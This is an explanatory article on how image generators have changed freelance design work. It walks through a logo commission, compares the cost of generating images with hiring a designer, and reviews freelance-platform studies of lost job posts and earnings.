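# Generative AI and Freelance Design Work: Which Commissions Are Displaced and Which Remain

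## What clients commission and what image generators can do

Freelance designers and illustrators make artwork on commission for clients who do not employ them. The client pays for a specific piece, and the designer makes it to a brief, the client's description of what the artwork must show, do and fit. Small businesses commission logos, authors commission characters, game developers commission pictures and models for their games, and companies and teachers commission diagrams. Since 2022, these clients have also been able to use image generators, AI tools that make or edit pictures from written instructions, example pictures or both. How much paid work has moved to these tools depends on the artwork and on which parts of a commission the client needed a person for.

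### One commission, from brief to rights

Suppose a coffee roaster wants a logo and agrees to pay a freelance designer $400. The brief may be a single paragraph with the firm's name, a preference for mountains, and a list of places where the logo will appear. Most briefs leave out things that matter, so the designer asks whether the logo will be printed on brown paper bags in a single colour and whether a competitor already uses a mountain. At this stage the client is paying for someone to turn a vague request into specific requirements, though few invoices list that work.

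The designer then sketches perhaps three rough directions, two of which the client will reject. The client is paying for ideas and the chance to compare them, but also for the designer's judgement about what to leave out, since the designer has usually discarded many more before showing any.

The client picks a direction and asks for a thicker line or a smaller mountain, but the same lettering. Contracts commonly include two or three rounds of revision, and designers charge for more. The client is paying for control in these rounds. The designer makes a local edit, changing one part of the picture and leaving the rest as it was.

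Then the designer prepares the final files. The roaster needs a vector file, which stores the drawing as shapes, so that a sign maker can enlarge it to cover a van and another designer can edit it next year. The designer will probably also supply a pixel version with a transparent background for the website, a one-colour version for the bags and the exact colour codes. The client pays for files that printers and web developers can use without further work.

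In most countries a freelancer owns the copyright in the artwork as soon as they draw it, and payment alone does not transfer it. The contract either assigns the copyright to the client or grants a licence for particular uses. The roaster will want the assignment, along with the designer's assurance that the mark does not copy anyone else's. A client who uses an image generator gets weaker rights, since in the United States nobody owns the copyright in a picture that a machine made without human authorship.

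### What makes each kind of artwork usable

Design commissions differ in what they need most, and for a logo it is the vector file. A pixel image of a logo can look finished on a phone but blurred and jagged on the side of a van. Software can trace a pixel image into shapes, but the outlines are often ragged and a designer has to redraw them. A logo must also be recognizable at the size of a fingernail and differ from other firms' registered trademarks.

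Some character art commissions call for a single image, and others for a consistent series. A player of a tabletop role-playing game may want one portrait of an elf, and the job is done once it looks right. An author of a children's book needs the same child on thirty pages, running, asleep or seen from behind. The author is paying for character consistency, meaning that the face, costume and proportions stay the same in every picture. Even an excellent picture could be unusable if it doesn't match the others.

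Game assets are the pictures, textures, icons and 3D models that a game displays, and they have to work in the engine, the software that runs the game. A walking figure needs a transparent background and frames that line up so that it doesn't jitter. A patch of grass has to repeat without a visible seam. A 3D model needs few enough polygons for the game to run smoothly and an internal skeleton that lets animators move it. All the assets should look as though the same artist made them.

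A simple diagram, such as a flowchart or a labelled drawing of a cell, needs correct labels and links. One arrow pointing the wrong way makes it inaccurate, even if it is well drawn. But the client often knows the right answer already and can check the diagram in a minute, which is rarely true of a logo file or a 3D model.

### How image generators work

Developers train image generators on pictures paired with text. In 2021, OpenAI published CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, and later systems used similar links between words and images to guide image generation. Much of the training material came from the open web. The makers of Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known early tools, trained it on LAION-5B, a collection of pictures and captions. Ghosh and Fossas (2022) objected in *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* that the collection disregarded the copyright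 notices artists had posted with their work.

Most of the 2022 tools use a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise at each step. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise, typically tens of times, while the written instruction guides each prediction. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so a user can generate fifty pictures of a mountain in a few minutes.

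An image generator produces a grid of pixels, without separate shapes, layers or lettering that a designer could select and move. In the early tools, changing the prompt produced a new image, so a client who wanted to change only the size of a mountain got a different mountain, lettering and layout. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in 2022, let users erase a region and fill it again, but they had to mark the region by hand, and the new part might not match the rest.

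These tools were cheap from the start. In 2022, according to Ghosh and Fossas, 115 runs of DALL-E 2 cost $15 (about 13 cents each), unrestricted use of Midjourney cost $30 a month, and a thousand pictures from Stable Diffusion's official interface cost £10. That same year Jason Allen, a video game designer in Colorado, won first prize in the digital art category at the state fair with a picture from Midjourney.

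Editing by conversation arrived in 2025. OpenAI added a new image model to ChatGPT early that year and made it available to other firms' software in April, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Google followed later in the year with Nano Banana, a series of generation and editing models built on Gemini, its general AI model, according to Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page. These systems take the earlier picture as input along with the new instruction, so a user can write "make the mountain smaller" and get back something close to the same logo.

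Releases since then have mostly focused on revisions. In December 2025, OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) promised precise edits that keep other details intact. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) reports that the April 2026 version plans layouts and produces consistent sets of pictures. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the September version, which lets users pin comments to spots on the picture, draw a rough sketch as a starting point and ask for a transparent background. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* also reports better accuracy and layout in infographics.

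On the day of release, the programmer Simon Willison gave the model a line chart and the instruction "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully" (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). The resulting picture showed a titled chart with axes and a rising line, and a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it. This is one favorable example. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for edits, and independent tests of precision still find mistakes. Even so, the tools have clearly advanced since 2022, when they could replace the sketches in the roaster's commission. The 2026 tools also accept a drawing as part of the brief and take revision notes, though the final file is usually still a grid of pixels.

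### Which tools lead in late 2026

The public rankings of image generators are based on votes. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gives two randomly chosen generators the same instruction and asks members of the public to pick the picture that better matches it. The firm turns the votes into Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning.

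Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, as of the end of September 2026, covers the whole period. Prices are for images generated through the developer's own API.

| Model | Maker | Release | Score | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | September 2022 | 542 | $20 |
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | September 2023 | 776 | $40 |
| Midjourney v6 | Midjourney | December 2023 | 874 | not sold this way |
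| GPT Image 1 (high) | OpenAI | April 2025 | 1010 | $167 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | November 2025 | 1100 | $134 |
| GPT Image 2 (high) | OpenAI | April 2026 | 1171 | $211 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | August 2026 | 1148 | $38.90 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | September 2026 | 1195 | $210.70 |

If the ratings follow the usual scale, voters would prefer Sunburst to DALL-E 2 about 98 times in 100, and to OpenAI's previous model only about 53 times in 100. Fifty attempts at the roaster's logo would cost about $10.50 with Sunburst and under $2 with Microsoft's model, which is rated 47 points lower.

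Sunburst also headed Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, with 1181 points against 1135 for the Microsoft model. It was still first among comparable models on 30 October, according to *Meilleurs générateurs d'images par IA* (Fernandez, 2026), a comparison for a Paris web agency. The comparison warns that the ranking does not properly cover Midjourney's current version. On Arena, a separate voting site, OpenAI led by 104 points in June (Arena, 2026), and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported second place for its model in August. Chinese models are close behind the leaders. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered Arena's board in eleventh place in the last week of November (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026), and SenseNova U1 Pro came sixth on a third site, Design Arena, behind OpenAI's models (EconoTimes, *SenseNova U1 Pro Places Sixth in Both Design Arena Image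 Rankings*, 2026).

For a client with a job to finish, the order of the top five models matters less than it seems. Everypixel, a company that sells image tools, had thirteen production professionals try the leading models. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports that they favoured different models for quick exploration, controlled editing and detailed finishing. People also vote on how a picture looks on a screen, so the rankings don't measure whether the file is suitable for printing, for example on a van. In a small blog's comparison, *Best AI image tools 2026* (Botmonster Tech, 2026), Recraft was the only tool that exported true vector files. Its best entry on the Artificial Analysis board ranked 27th.

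### Freelance platforms and three forms of substitution

Many small commissions go through freelance platforms, websites where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs. On Upwork, the client usually posts a job with a description and a budget, freelancers send proposals with a price, and the client chooses one. On Fiverr, designers mostly list fixed packages that clients order, such as three logo concepts with two revisions for $150. Designers there often charge extra for vector files, more revisions and commercial rights, so some stages of a commission have a visible price. The platform takes a percentage, publishes ratings, and holds the client's money until the client accepts the work.

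Freelance platforms record job posts, proposals, contracts and payments, so economists can follow demand for design work almost week by week. The records are imperfect because many clients post a job and then hire nobody, and a client who finds a good illustrator may later hire that person outside the platform.

Substitution means that a client uses AI for work they would otherwise have paid for. It can eliminate a job, shrink it, or lower its fee. A coffee roaster might make a logo in ChatGPT without posting the job, so a designer unknowingly loses $400. The roaster might instead generate thirty mountain images, pick one, and pay a designer $150 to redraw it as a vector file. Or the roaster might order the full service but offer $250 instead of $400, because both sides know what the alternative costs.

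These losses appear in different data. When whole jobs vanish, the number of job posts falls. When clients do part of the job themselves, the number of posts may hold steady, or even rise as clients ask freelancers to clean up AI images, while the average contract shrinks. Lower fees show up only in the prices of comparable jobs. A study that counts only job posts can miss a lot of lost income.

The words "would otherwise have paid for" also exclude many pictures. OpenAI reports that people make more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, and most of those people would never have hired an illustrator. A plausible account of displacement also doesn't establish that designers lost work. Ghosh and Fossas wrote in 2022 that some companies were turning away from graphic designers for simple tasks, but their main example was the Chinese retailer Alibaba's automated advertising system, and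 they inferred the lost hiring from it without counting any jobs.

### From AI exposure to measured effects

Before there were data on lost work, researchers estimated AI exposure, the share of an occupation's work that AI could do. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these estimates and found that they assess whether automating a task is feasible but ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast it happens. Illustration can score high and lose no work, for instance because clients want to own the copyright. The review also sorts tasks into simple and complex by four features: the knowledge they require, how clear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context they need. Tasks that score high on at least three are complex. A flowchart from a finished list of steps is therefore simple, and a set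 of characters for a half-built game is probably complex, but exposure scores for whole occupations don't distinguish between them.

To find out what actually happened, economists often use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Say that clients posted 100 design jobs a week before a new image generator came out and 80 a week afterwards. The drop of 20 might be the tool's doing, or the whole platform might have had a slow spring. So the researcher takes a comparison group, jobs that image generators cannot do, and finds that those posts went from 100 to 95. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

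(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −20 + 5 = −15 points.

Put another way, the researcher expected 95 design posts and saw 80, a shortfall of about 16%.

The calculation assumes that, without the new tool, design posts would have changed by the same amount as the comparison posts. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the tool, so they check whether the two groups moved together in the months before its release, and they try several comparison groups. The estimate can still overstate or understate the effect. If design posts were already on course to drop by 10 for other reasons, the tool's effect was −10. If chatbots caused 3 of the 5 losses in the comparison group, design would have lost 2 posts without AI, and the true effect was −18.

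## Theory: when a client uses AI and when a client hires

A difference-in-differences estimate can show how much design work has fallen, but not why it fell or which kinds of artwork will be affected next. Economists use theories of automation to answer those questions, and most of these theories analyze work as a set of tasks.

### Lost tasks and new tasks

In a task-based theory, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish several effects on the demand for labour. Workers lose the tasks that machines take over (the displacement effect). Production becomes cheaper, so customers can buy more, including more of what people still make (the productivity effect). New tasks may also appear that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect). Acemoglu and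 Restrepo attribute three decades of slowing employment growth to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

For the coffee roaster with the $400 logo, displacement means that the designer loses the work of sketching it. The roaster may spend the savings on an illustrated menu. Someone also has to clean up the AI-generated logo, a task no client paid for before 2022.

How far the savings make up for the loss depends on how much cheaper AI is. If the AI logo costs the roaster $390 in time and trouble, the designer loses $400 and the roaster has only $10 more to spend. If it costs $10, the roaster has $390 more but may not spend any of it on design. The effect on pay is also uncertain in theory. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages can rise when a tool takes over the less expert tasks and demand for specialists grows, and fall when it lets more people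 do expert work.

### The weakest step

The basic task theory treats each task separately, but a beautiful logo is worth little if the sign maker can't use the file. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI by multiplying the qualities of a job's tasks together.

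Suppose a designer splits the day between drawing and file preparation and scores 0.8 on each, so the product is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A generator then takes over the drawing, also at 0.8. The designer spends the whole day on files and raises that score to 0.95, so the product is worth 0.76. The designer has lost half the tasks but may still earn more, because the remaining one now matters more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other. The designer is protected only as long as a person does the remaining step better than the tool.

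*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the order of the steps. In its model, a person can do a step by hand, or give it to AI, check the result and try again until it is right. The person can also give AI several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last result. A chain requires less checking but fails more often, because every step in it has to succeed.

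In one of their examples, three steps take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. A person does the middle step faster alone than by repeatedly checking AI's attempts. If each step goes to whichever is faster, the job takes 35.4 units. If AI does all three and the person checks only the final result, it takes 15.6. Similarly, a client might let a generator keep redoing a whole poster until the lettering comes out right, even though a letterer would do that part better.

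AI should therefore save more when the steps it does well are consecutive. Sketching and revising are consecutive steps in a design commission, so a tool that could sketch but not revise missed this extra saving. Demirer and colleagues find that AI use clusters in consecutive steps, though their data cover occupations and business processes in general, not freelance commissions.

### Cheaper pictures and more pictures

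In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase coal use in British factories, because cheaper fuel would lead to more engines (Northeastern University, *What is Jevons Paradox?*). Cheaper pictures could likewise lead people to use more of them. For *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) had a language model estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would want if its price fell by 10%. The estimates placed graphic designers among the occupations with the most price-sensitive demand.

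Economists measure this sensitivity as elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in quantity for each 1% fall in price. Suppose clients order 100 logos at $400 each, and designers then use AI to cut the hours and the fee for each logo by a quarter. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients order about 154 logos and designers work 15% more hours in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, clients order about 115 and designers work 13% fewer hours. Total hours stay the same at an elasticity of 1.

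Richmond acknowledges that the elasticities are a language model's estimates, not measurements. They also describe the response to a small price cut at unchanged quality, whereas a roaster who replaces a $400 logo with $10 worth of time gets a price cut of more than 97%. Richmond allows that output could become so abundant that it overwhelms demand.

A bigger problem is that clients may make the extra pictures themselves. Fifty times as many blog illustrations would bring illustrators no work if nobody commissioned them. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary of the framework, considers both whether demand will grow and whether a person is still central to the work. Cheaper pictures help freelancers only where clients still have a reason to hire them.

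### The client's two costs

A client who has a brief and could either use AI or hire can compare two costs:

Cost of AI = (value of the client's time × time per attempt ÷ chance that an attempt meets the brief) + cost of finishing + expected loss from missed flaws

Cost of hiring = fee + value of the time spent briefing + expected loss from missed flaws

The division comes from Demirer and colleagues. The client needs two attempts on average if half of all attempts meet the brief, and ten if one in ten does. Finishing covers whatever the tool can't do, such as making a vector file. The expected loss is the chance that the client accepts a picture with a hidden flaw, multiplied by the damage the flaw does. Hiring also carries an expected loss, because designers miss things too.

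The formula leaves out the price of the tool, which is small next to the cost of the client's time. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) calculates that a standard picture on Adobe Firefly costs about half a US cent, since $9.99 a month buys 2,000 credits. Even the model that led the rankings in September 2026 cost only about 21 cents a picture. If the client's time is worth $40 an hour and an attempt takes five minutes, including writing the instruction and checking the result, each attempt uses $3.33 of the client's time.

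Five minutes may be slightly too long. In *Brief2Design* (2026), a test of design software, twelve participants took 2.2 to 3.4 minutes per picture on average, depending on the task and the tool. They made about four or five pictures per task, so each task took 12 to 14 minutes, which costs $8 to $9.50 at $40 an hour.

A client can also try AI first and hire only if it fails. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success times the cost of hiring exceeds the $3.33 cost of the attempt. When hiring costs $440, one success in 130 attempts is enough. Nearly every client should therefore try AI first if checking is quick.

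*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test on professional tasks from 44 occupations, shows how much slow checking can reduce the savings from using AI. Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI version. Before counting review, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. When an expert reviewed every attempt until one was good enough, it was 1.63 times cheaper. The older GPT-4o, which matched or beat the expert in one task out of eight, cost almost twice as much as having the expert do the work. Later models succeed more often, but someone still has to check their work.

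Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that image generators spread early because people can verify a picture in seconds. A client can judge how a picture looks that quickly, but checking whether it resembles a competitor's trademark usually takes much longer.

### Illustrative case: a blog picture

A small firm wants a picture of a rainy street for a blog post. Half of its attempts to generate one come out well, so it needs two on average, which take ten minutes and cost about $7. The picture needs no finishing because it only has to work on a screen. A missed flaw, such as a passer-by with six fingers, would cause some embarrassment at most.

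If an illustrator charges $30 and the briefing takes ten minutes, hiring costs about $37, including the client's time. AI is cheaper as long as its chance of success is at least 9%, so even a fairly poor generator would cost less than hiring.

### Illustrative case: twelve matching poses

A game developer needs twelve poses of the same fox, with an identical face and costume in each. An illustrator charges $600, and writing the brief takes an hour of the developer's time, worth $40, so hiring costs $640. Suppose each AI-generated pose has a 50% chance of being acceptable.

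If every change produces a whole new sheet, all twelve poses must be right in the same attempt. The chance of that is 0.5^12, or 1 in 4,096, so the developer would need 4,096 attempts on average, which would take 341 hours and cost about $13,650. The developer would instead give up within the first hour or two and hire the illustrator.

If the developer can redo one pose and keep the others, each pose takes two attempts on average. That comes to 24 attempts, which take two hours and cost $80. The tool now allows local edits, but it draws no better than before.

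| Chance that a pose comes right | Cost if all twelve must come right together | Cost if each can be redone alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $13,650 | $80 |
| 60% | $1,530 | $67 |
| 70% | $241 | $57 |
| 80% | $49 | $50 |
| 90% | $12 | $44 |

Without local edits, the developer switches from hiring to using AI at about 65%. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI likewise changes little until it crosses a threshold, and then several steps move to AI at once. With local edits, AI is cheaper than the illustrator even at a 7% chance per pose. In the last two rows, the whole sheet is cheaper because a single five-minute check covers all twelve poses, which is optimistic.

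The figure of 4,096 also assumes that the poses succeed or fail independently. If the tool tends to get the whole sheet either right or wrong, the developer needs far fewer attempts. Failures can also repeat from one attempt to the next. If the tool can't draw the fox from behind, trying again may not help.

The edits also have to leave the other poses alone. The developer can go back to the previous version, so an edit that spoils another pose just counts as a failed attempt. If nine edits in ten leave the other poses intact, the cost rises from $80 to $89. If only one in ten does, it rises to $800, and the developer hires a freelancer. These success rates are invented, but tests of editing precision measure real ones.

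### Illustrative case: a logo

Hiring costs the roaster $440, which covers the $400 fee and an hour of briefing. Suppose that one AI attempt in five gives an acceptable mountain, so the attempts cost about $17, and that a designer charges $150 to redraw the result as a vector file. Using AI then costs about $167, or about $273 less than hiring.

The logo may also resemble another firm's registered trademark. The roaster would then have to replace the bags, the sign and the lettering on the van, and perhaps pay a lawyer. We assume the chance of this is 5% with a generated logo and 1% with a designer who knows the local competition.

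| Cost of a clash | AI, including expected loss | Designer, including expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $217 | $450 | AI |
| $5,000 | $417 | $490 | AI |
| $10,000 | $667 | $540 | Designer |
| $50,000 | $2,667 | $940 | Designer |

Hiring becomes the better choice when a clash would cost more than about $6,800. A roaster with a market stall and a box of paper bags is better off using AI, while a chain with forty shops is better off hiring. If a tool could also produce a clean vector file, the threshold would rise to about $10,600 and the designer would lose the $150 as well.

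The designer can also keep the job by charging less. If a clash would cost $5,000, the AI logo costs $417 and hiring a designer costs the roaster $90 on top of the fee, so the roaster will pay a fee of up to $327.

The result depends on how well the roaster can check a logo. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much work to give to AI and how carefully to check it. The worker's expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking ability can flip it. If the roaster spends an hour searching trademark registers before settling on any logo, generated or drawn, and the search catches half of all clashes, the threshold doubles to about $13,700. If it catches 80%, the threshold is about $34,200.

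Huang and colleagues also distinguish the worker who makes the choice from the institution that bears the damage. A marketing assistant who saves $273 of this year's budget and expects to leave before any lawyer's letter arrives will choose the AI generator even when the firm would be better off hiring.

### Predictions and what would contradict them

The model predicts the most substitution where clients can see the flaws and the flaws do little harm. Blog pictures and one-off character portraits fit this description, as do simple diagrams when the client already knows what they should show. It predicts slower substitution for sets of images that must match and for game assets that must work in an engine. For logos, it predicts that small clients will switch to AI and that clients with more to lose will keep hiring.

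Catalini and colleagues similarly sort work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it, but they make a different prediction about logos. They expect competition to push people into using output unchecked when it is cheap to make and too expensive to check. Roasters would then use generated logos even where the expected loss is high enough to justify hiring a designer. If expensive brand identities moved to AI as fast as cheap logos, that would support their theory and count against a model in which clients weigh hidden risks.

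Once clients can change one part of an AI image without redrawing the rest, they should start using AI for matching sets and for work that needs many revisions, as well as for single pictures. Editing by conversation arrived in 2025, so commissions for single pictures should have fallen before then, and those for matching sets only afterwards. If both fell equally in 2022 and 2023, when changing one pose usually meant redrawing the whole sheet, then the difficulty of getting everything right at once was not what kept clients hiring.

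Evidence that clients keep paying $30 for simple blog pictures they could make for $7 would also count against the model. If commissions for the most exposed pictures grew because designers had become cheaper, the demand-expansion argument would explain more than the client's two costs do.

These tests have to use the order and timing of the losses, because the expected loss is hard to observe, and anyone who can choose its value after seeing the data can explain almost any result.

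### What the model leaves out

In the formula, an attempt either meets the brief or fails. But clients also care about taste, and a good illustrator may deliver something better than they asked for. The formula has no term for this, so it understates the value of designers whose clients come to them for their style. It also leaves out trust. Some clients will pay more to deal with a person they can still reach next year, and some dislike AI pictures or fear that their customers do.

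The theory also compares two end states, AI or a designer, and leaves out the months in between. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the same criticism of most economic models of automation, which leave out displaced workers' unemployment and mismatched skills.

Another gap is that many clients don't know what they want. The tasks in *GDPval* came with their full context, and results got worse when testers supplied less. Non-experts often struggle to get started with an image generator and to choose and modify instructions, according to earlier research summarized in *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025). Even experienced users may change their minds as they go. *IdeaBlocks* (2025) studied how hard it is to express an idea that keeps developing. It had seven people who had used image generators for design spend 40 minutes exploring mascots for their company or university department and state their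 intention at every step.

While a client is still changing the brief, the chance that an attempt meets it isn't fixed. This is a reason to hire someone who asks good questions. But looking at pictures can also help the client find out what they want, and at $3.33 an attempt, they can see thirty pictures of mountains for about $100 before talking to anyone.

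## Job posts and contracts on freelance platforms

Freelance platforms provide the most direct evidence on these predictions, because clients who no longer need a designer stop posting jobs. The main academic studies use records from about 2021 to 2023, an early period for image generators. Figures for 2025 and 2026 better reflect today's tools but are less reliable, since most are raw counts or come from companies with a stake in the results.

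### Fewer posts for graphic design and 3D modelling

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (published in *Management Science* in 2025) that posts for image creation fell by 17% after the first popular image generators came out. They collected 1,386,642 job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed international platform.

Clients on this platform label each job with skill tags, such as "Video Editing". Demirci and colleagues used an algorithm to group tags that often appear together, and kept eight of the resulting categories for their main analysis. Two of these, graphic design and 3D modelling, make up the image creation group. The comparison group, which they call manual-intensive, consists of data entry, audio services and video services. They counted the weekly posts in each category and country, including only fixed-price jobs (about 80% of the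 total) and excluding those with the top 1% of budgets.

After the release of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, job posts fell by 18.49% in graphic design and 15.57% in 3D modelling, relative to the comparison group. Other difference-in-differences methods gave similar results, including one that weights the comparison group so that its earlier trend matches that of the affected group.

The averages in the February 2024 draft are enough to reproduce these estimates. They are natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.10 means a drop of roughly 10%.

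| Category | Average log of weekly posts per country, before | After | Change | Share of all posts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | 22.15% | 24.29% |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 | 5.45% | 5.95% |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 8.45% | 8.82% |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 2.86% | 3.63% |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.87% | 1.06% |

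The three comparison categories fell by 0.15 on average, or about 14%, while graphic design fell by 0.36, or about 30%. The difference of 0.21 is a relative drop of nearly 19%, almost exactly the published estimate. Posts for jobs that the image generators of 2022 could not do therefore fell about two fifths as much as design posts.

The last two columns suggest a much smaller loss. Graphic design and 3D modelling together rose from 27.6% of all posts to 30.2%, and the comparison group rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. There were 2.27 image-creation posts for each comparison post before the tools came out and 2.24 afterwards, a relative drop of about 1%.

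The two calculations weight countries differently. The logarithms give a country with five design posts a week as much weight as one with five hundred, whereas the shares add up all posts, so the largest markets dominate. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add one to every weekly count. Halving 20 posts to 10 then registers as a 48% fall, but halving 2 to 1 registers as 33%. Audio and video jobs are scarce in most countries, so if Demirci and colleagues made the usual adjustment, their comparison group would look steadier than it was. The 17% may be a fair estimate for a typical country but overstate how many commissions disappeared worldwide.

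The drop in 3D modelling is hard to attribute to AI. The tools of 2022 made flat pictures, which a game developer cannot rotate or animate. Some clients may have ordered 3D models only to get a picture of a product, and they could switch to AI. But the downturn in the cryptocurrency industry may also have reduced posts for both 3D modelling and graphic design. Demirci and colleagues set aside posts for blockchain and cryptocurrency work because of this downturn, but it also ended the boom in NFTs, digital collectibles whose sellers had commissioned character art and 3D avatars. A post for an NFT portrait could easily carry illustration tags and end up under graphic design instead.

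For chatbots, the researchers have extra evidence that AI caused the decline. They built an index of how often people searched Google for ChatGPT together with a type of work, such as "ChatGPT writing". An increase of one standard deviation in this index was associated with about 8% fewer posts in a category. The index covers only searches for ChatGPT, so it does not support the image result in the same way.

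The categories are also too broad to show which kinds of artwork clients stopped ordering. Graphic design includes a $30 blog picture and a full brand identity. A 17% drop could mean that job posts fell by a sixth for every kind of work, or that they fell by half for blog pictures and not at all for brand identities.

### What designers earned

On the platform that Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted, so a drop in posts does not necessarily mean an equal drop in commissions. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, counted the jobs that freelancers got, using the public Upwork work histories of about 81,000 freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They explain in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that Upwork suits this purpose because its jobs are usually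 short and have well-defined results, so clients can change their hiring quickly.

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers who sold design, image and art services with freelancers in less affected occupations. They dated the change to 2022, when OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April and Midjourney came out in July. Designers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group.

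These losses are small for most people in the data. The average freelancer started a job every two to three months and earned about $200 a month. If designers were typical, they lost about $10 a month and one job every eight to twelve years. Since earnings fell by a larger percentage than the number of jobs, the remaining jobs must have paid about 3% less on average. Either clients were doing part of the work themselves or they were paying lower fees for the same work, but these data don't show which.

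A 17% fall in job posts is compatible with a 2.1% fall in contracts because not every post leads to a hire. Suppose clients post 100 design jobs and hire for 25 of them. If 17 posts disappear and none of them would have led to a hire, designers still get 25 jobs. If the lost posts were as likely to lead to a hire as the rest, designers get about 21. Clients who were only looking around probably had the most reason to try a free tool, so hires should have fallen by less than posts.

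Hui and colleagues' sample also misses some losses because it includes only profiles that were active in April 2023. A designer who lost every client in 2022 and closed the account does not appear, and the designers who stayed may have picked up some of that person's work. The 2.1% is an average per freelancer, so if a third of designers had left Upwork and total design work had fallen by a third, the average for those who remained would not have changed.

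Upwork's best designers did no better than the rest. Hui and colleagues measured quality by past jobs and earnings, the skill level of earlier work, client ratings and hourly rates. Freelancers who scored higher on these measures were not protected, and there were signs that those at the top lost more. They report this for generative AI in general, and discuss whether AI may narrow the gap between weak and strong workers. A client who once needed an expensive illustrator to get a polished picture can now get one from a novice using Midjourney.

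This finding counts against part of the theory, because top designers should lose less if clients with more at stake keep hiring and choose strong designers. But a top freelancer on Upwork may not be working for those clients. A designer with a hundred five-star reviews may have earned them from a hundred small logos, the jobs the theory predicts will be displaced first. Hui and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the most skilled people on Upwork are highly skilled compared with the wider workforce. The data mostly exclude the large design agencies that handle expensive brand identities.

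### A study that found little effect

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023. Their main subject is ChatGPT. They sorted jobs into 1,082 small markets by the skills required, and compared the 917 markets more exposed to language models with the rest. In the exposed markets, posts fell by 22.1%, bids by 16.8% and the value of completed contracts by 31.5%. (They read the regression's logarithms directly as percentages, which slightly overstates a fall. The drop in posts is properly 19.8%.)

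Liu and colleagues left image work out of this comparison by removing every skill combination that included an image-related skill, roughly 76,000 of the 485,370 that clients had used to describe their jobs. In an appendix, they analyze image-related work separately and find little effect from the first public image generator.

The choice of release date could account for much of the disagreement with Demirci and colleagues. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but admitted people gradually from a waiting list, and opened it to everyone only in late September. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion became widely available in between, so a small firm had little chance of using any of these tools in May. If design posts dropped by 20% from October onwards, a study that treats April to December as the period after the release would average six months of no change with three months of a 20% drop,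 and report a fall of about 7%. A study that starts this period in October would report the full 20%.

The choice of comparison jobs matters just as much. Demirci and colleagues estimate that, relative to manual work, writing posts fell by 30.37% after ChatGPT's release and graphic design posts fell by 18.49% after the release of image generators. Someone who compared design directly with writing would conclude that design posts had grown by about 17%. Chatbots can also do some data entry, which would make the 17% an underestimate.

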